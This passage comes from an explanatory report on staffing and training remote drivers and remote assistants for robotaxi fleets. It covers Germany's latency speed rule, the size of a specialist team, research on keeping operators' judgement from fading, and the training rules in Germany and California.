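Germany links speed to delay in its ordinance on remote driving, which appeared in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The time for the picture to reach the driver and the time for her command to reach the vehicle should together not exceed 0.2 seconds. If they do, she must slow down until the car travels no further during the delay than it would have travelled in 0.2 seconds at its earlier speed:

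new speed = old speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the speed limit to 40 km/h, and a delay of 0.3 seconds lowers it to about 33 km/h. The control desk must alert the operator when the delay passes 0.2 seconds. It must also always show the current delay, the car's path and its estimated stopping distance, so the operator doesn't have to judge all of this from memory.

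The German formula keeps the distance a car travels during the delay constant, regardless of how much room the driver has. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, which may be acceptable on an open road but is far too much beside a fence. In a tight space, a company could calculate the speed limit from the size of the gap. If the car must not travel more than half a metre before a correction takes effect, and the delay is 0.3 seconds, the limit should be about 3.7 mph. Tesla's limit is 10 mph, and its cars hit the fence and the barricade at 8 and 9 mph.

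The vehicle can also brake by itself when the remote driver steers towards something its sensors detect. This could catch the typical errors of someone out of practice, such as turning too far or braking late, at least when the object is large and visible. It would help less with hidden objects, like the tree stump in Houston.

The remote driver may also have to overrule the check. If the car stopped because it mistook an empty bag for a rock, an automatic brake that relies on the same sensors will stop it again. If she switches the brake off, she has no protection from her own mistakes. It might be better to let her dismiss that one object and leave the check on for everything else. That part of her job would then be remote assistance, which she practises every day.

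### Ten specialists

Using the earlier Waymo-based estimate, suppose a type of case arises four times a week across the fleet. The table shows, for different team sizes, how often each person would meet it if the company divided these cases evenly among the team's members and each worked 40 hours a week.

| People who take the case | Average gap for each person | Average number on duty | Chance that one person sees none in three months |
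|---|---|---|---|
| 294 (all staff) | 73 weeks | 70 | 84% |
| 30 | 7.5 weeks | 7.1 | 18% |
| 10 | 2.5 weeks | 2.4 | Under 1% |
| 5 | 1.25 weeks | 1.2 | Almost none |

The last column assumes that cases arrive at random. Ten people seems about right for this fleet. A week has 168 hours, so staffing two desks day and night takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each. A team of ten can do that and has 64 hours a week left for holidays, illness and training. People in a team of five would each get more practice, but if one had flu, the desk could be empty at night.

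Two drivers on duty are normally plenty. If each case takes 15 minutes, the chance that a second one arrives while the first is in progress is about 0.6%. But cases don't always arrive at random. A blackout or flood can strand dozens of vehicles at once and overwhelm a small team just when the city most needs clear roads. The field crew is the backup for those days.

A team of ten specialists is also expensive, because the company pays for 400 hours of work a week and needs only one hour of remote driving, in four cases of 15 minutes. The specialists need other work, and ordinary remote assistance is an obvious choice because it keeps their judgement in practice. They could also practise driving in a simulator. Half an hour each per week would take the team five hours, compared with 147 hours if all 294 staff had to stay ready to drive.

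A specialist team has a less visible drawback. If the hardest cases go to ten people, the other 284 assistants no longer practise them but still have to recognise one when it appears on their screens. An assistant who doesn't notice that a question is hard will answer it herself. Assistants therefore need regular practice at deciding when to pass a case on. The handover is also a risk, because the specialist joins late and depends on what the assistant tells her.

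France's transport infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2024), considers whether several agents in the same control centre should share the safety-related tasks around remote intervention. It suggests that its work could inform later discussion of operators' skills and qualifications.

At a small company with a twentieth of the miles, the same case would arise once every five weeks, and even on a team of five, each person would see it only about twice a year. The company could hire remote drivers from a business that drives cars remotely every day, but those drivers would have to get used to the small company's displays and vehicles. For most small fleets, a van with two people in it is probably better.

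### Keeping judgement in use

A specialist team doesn't help the ordinary assistant who has approved a hundred good plans in a row. Researchers in other fields have tested three measures that could help her, but not on remote assistants.

The software can have the remote assistant give her own reading of the scene before it shows its guess. At the roadworks, she might have to mark which lane is open before she sees the vehicle's plan. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two similar ones with 199 people who had an AI adviser. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. But they rated the designs that helped most the worst, so assistants under time pressure might try to get round them.

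The same measure can also make people reject correct suggestions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record an opinion first agreed with the software less often, whether it was right or wrong. Both experiments show that the measure makes people think for themselves, but neither followed people for the months needed to show whether it preserves skill. A company could use it on perhaps one request in 20, to limit the delay and see how well remote assistants do without a suggestion.

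The company can also replay rare cases from its logs as practice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a later study, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again. The practice probably changed their readiness to report a target more than it improved their eyesight or knowledge. It could still help an assistant who has got used to answering "No" to questions about school buses.

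Airport security has used a version of this for years, adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A robotaxi company could replay an old case among the live requests, with no vehicle waiting for the answer. One five-minute replay a week for each of the 294 assistants would take about 25 of the 11,760 hours they work. Assistants would need to know about the replays, and the system should not send one while real vehicles are waiting.

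Replays would also solve much of the measurement problem. If each assistant answered one replay a week, a company of Waymo's size could collect 4,600 answers to rare cases in about 16 weeks instead of the 22 years estimated earlier, and it would know how long each person had gone without a similar case. The company would first have to establish the right answer to each case, preferably by having several experienced people review it.

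The third measure is to tell assistants how their answers turned out, since people need feedback to develop reliable judgement. In a large review published in 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Feedback tended to work better when it directed attention to the task instead of the person, so an assistant would probably learn more from a short clip with a reviewer's note, such as "the worker was waving at the lorry", than from a score that ranks her against her colleagues. Some of the notes should cover answers that caused no trouble.

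Refresher training is the obvious way to maintain procedural and steering skills. In *Counteracting Skill Decay* (2014), Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank trained people to operate a simulated waste-water plant, gave some of them a refresher and tested everyone again later. The refreshers, which ranged from practising the task to rehearsing it mentally, helped people retain what they had learned. This is encouraging for rarely used procedures, such as what to do after a collision, because some refreshers need little equipment. But the experiment lasted only weeks, so it doesn't show whether staff should be retrained every three months or every year. Mental rehearsal is also unlikely to be enough for remote steering. Practice in a simulator that reproduces the real delay, including its variation, would be closer to the actual task.

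### What the rules require

Germany and California have separate requirements for the two roles, and AVSC has guidance for remote assistants. The table compares what a person needs to start the job with what she must do to keep it.

| Rules | Role | To start | To stay in the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC guidance, August 2026 | Remote assistant | Training, qualification and assessment, all voluntary for companies | Recurrent and remedial training |
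| German rules for autonomous vehicles | Technical supervisor | An engineering or technician's qualification, the manufacturer's training, a licence | Yearly training and a practical test, apparently only for helpers |
| German remote-driving ordinance, in force since December 2025 | Remote driver | Age 21, three years with a licence, training | Regular checks of driving, with no set interval |
| California, approved April 2026 | Remote assistant | A licence, with training and certification for each type of request | No set refresher interval |
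| California, approved April 2026 | Remote driver | A state permit, three years with a licence, a good driving record, with training and certification for each type of task | Continued eligibility, but no set refresher interval |

The newest guidance is SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, published on 25 August 2026. It covers training and the human factors that affect a remote assistant's performance. It has no counterpart for remote drivers, and companies do not have to follow it.

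The German rules for technical supervisors mainly emphasise knowledge of the machine. A supervisor needs a qualification in a field such as mechanical, electrical or aerospace engineering, which should help with diagnosis. She can delegate work to helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. This is the only rule in the table that clearly requires people to practise rare failures on a fixed schedule. Its wording doesn't seem to cover the supervisor herself, even though she also has to take over manual driving if a defect has stopped the vehicle.

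Germany's remote drivers don't need an engineering background. Their training must cover the causes of latency and how to compensate for it, how to take over a vehicle and hand it back, and how to drive in different light, weather and traffic. The employer must check their competence regularly by accompanying or recording drives or by testing them in a simulator. It must not let anyone who fails these checks drive, and it must retrain drivers after technical changes. These rules come closest to treating remote driving as a skill that can fade, though "regularly" could mean every month or every two years. The authorities can attach further conditions to a company's permit, such as speed limits or extra control room staff, according to the law firm CMS's note on the ordinance, *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

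Under California's testing rules, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company may give a request only to an assistant certified for that type of request, and must keep a list of who holds which certificate. The same applies to remote driving tasks, so someone certified to move a car out of a car park can't automatically drive one on a motorway. But a certificate doesn't show when the person last did the task. The rules also require companies to assess fatigue risk for remote drivers but don't repeat this in the section on assistants, although tired assistants can misread a scene too. Some provisions of the new regulations took effect on approval and others come in later.

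The definitions of the two roles affect which standards a worker has to meet. California changed its draft definitions to match SAE's after companies complained that the drafts didn't fit industry practice. A remote assistant there may alert the ADS that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. Someone who watches a robotaxi, ready to press a stop button, could therefore count as an assistant in California and not need a remote driver's permit, if the button only alerts the ADS. Under the British definition, the same person would be a remote driver.

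None of these rules requires a company to measure how long its staff keep their skills, but the German ordinance may produce some evidence. It requires the company that keeps a remotely driven vehicle to commission independent research on several questions, including how the work affects the remote driver. The company must also submit yearly interim reports and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first final reports are due in late 2028 at the earliest. If the companies ask, the researchers could record whether remote drivers drive worse after a break.
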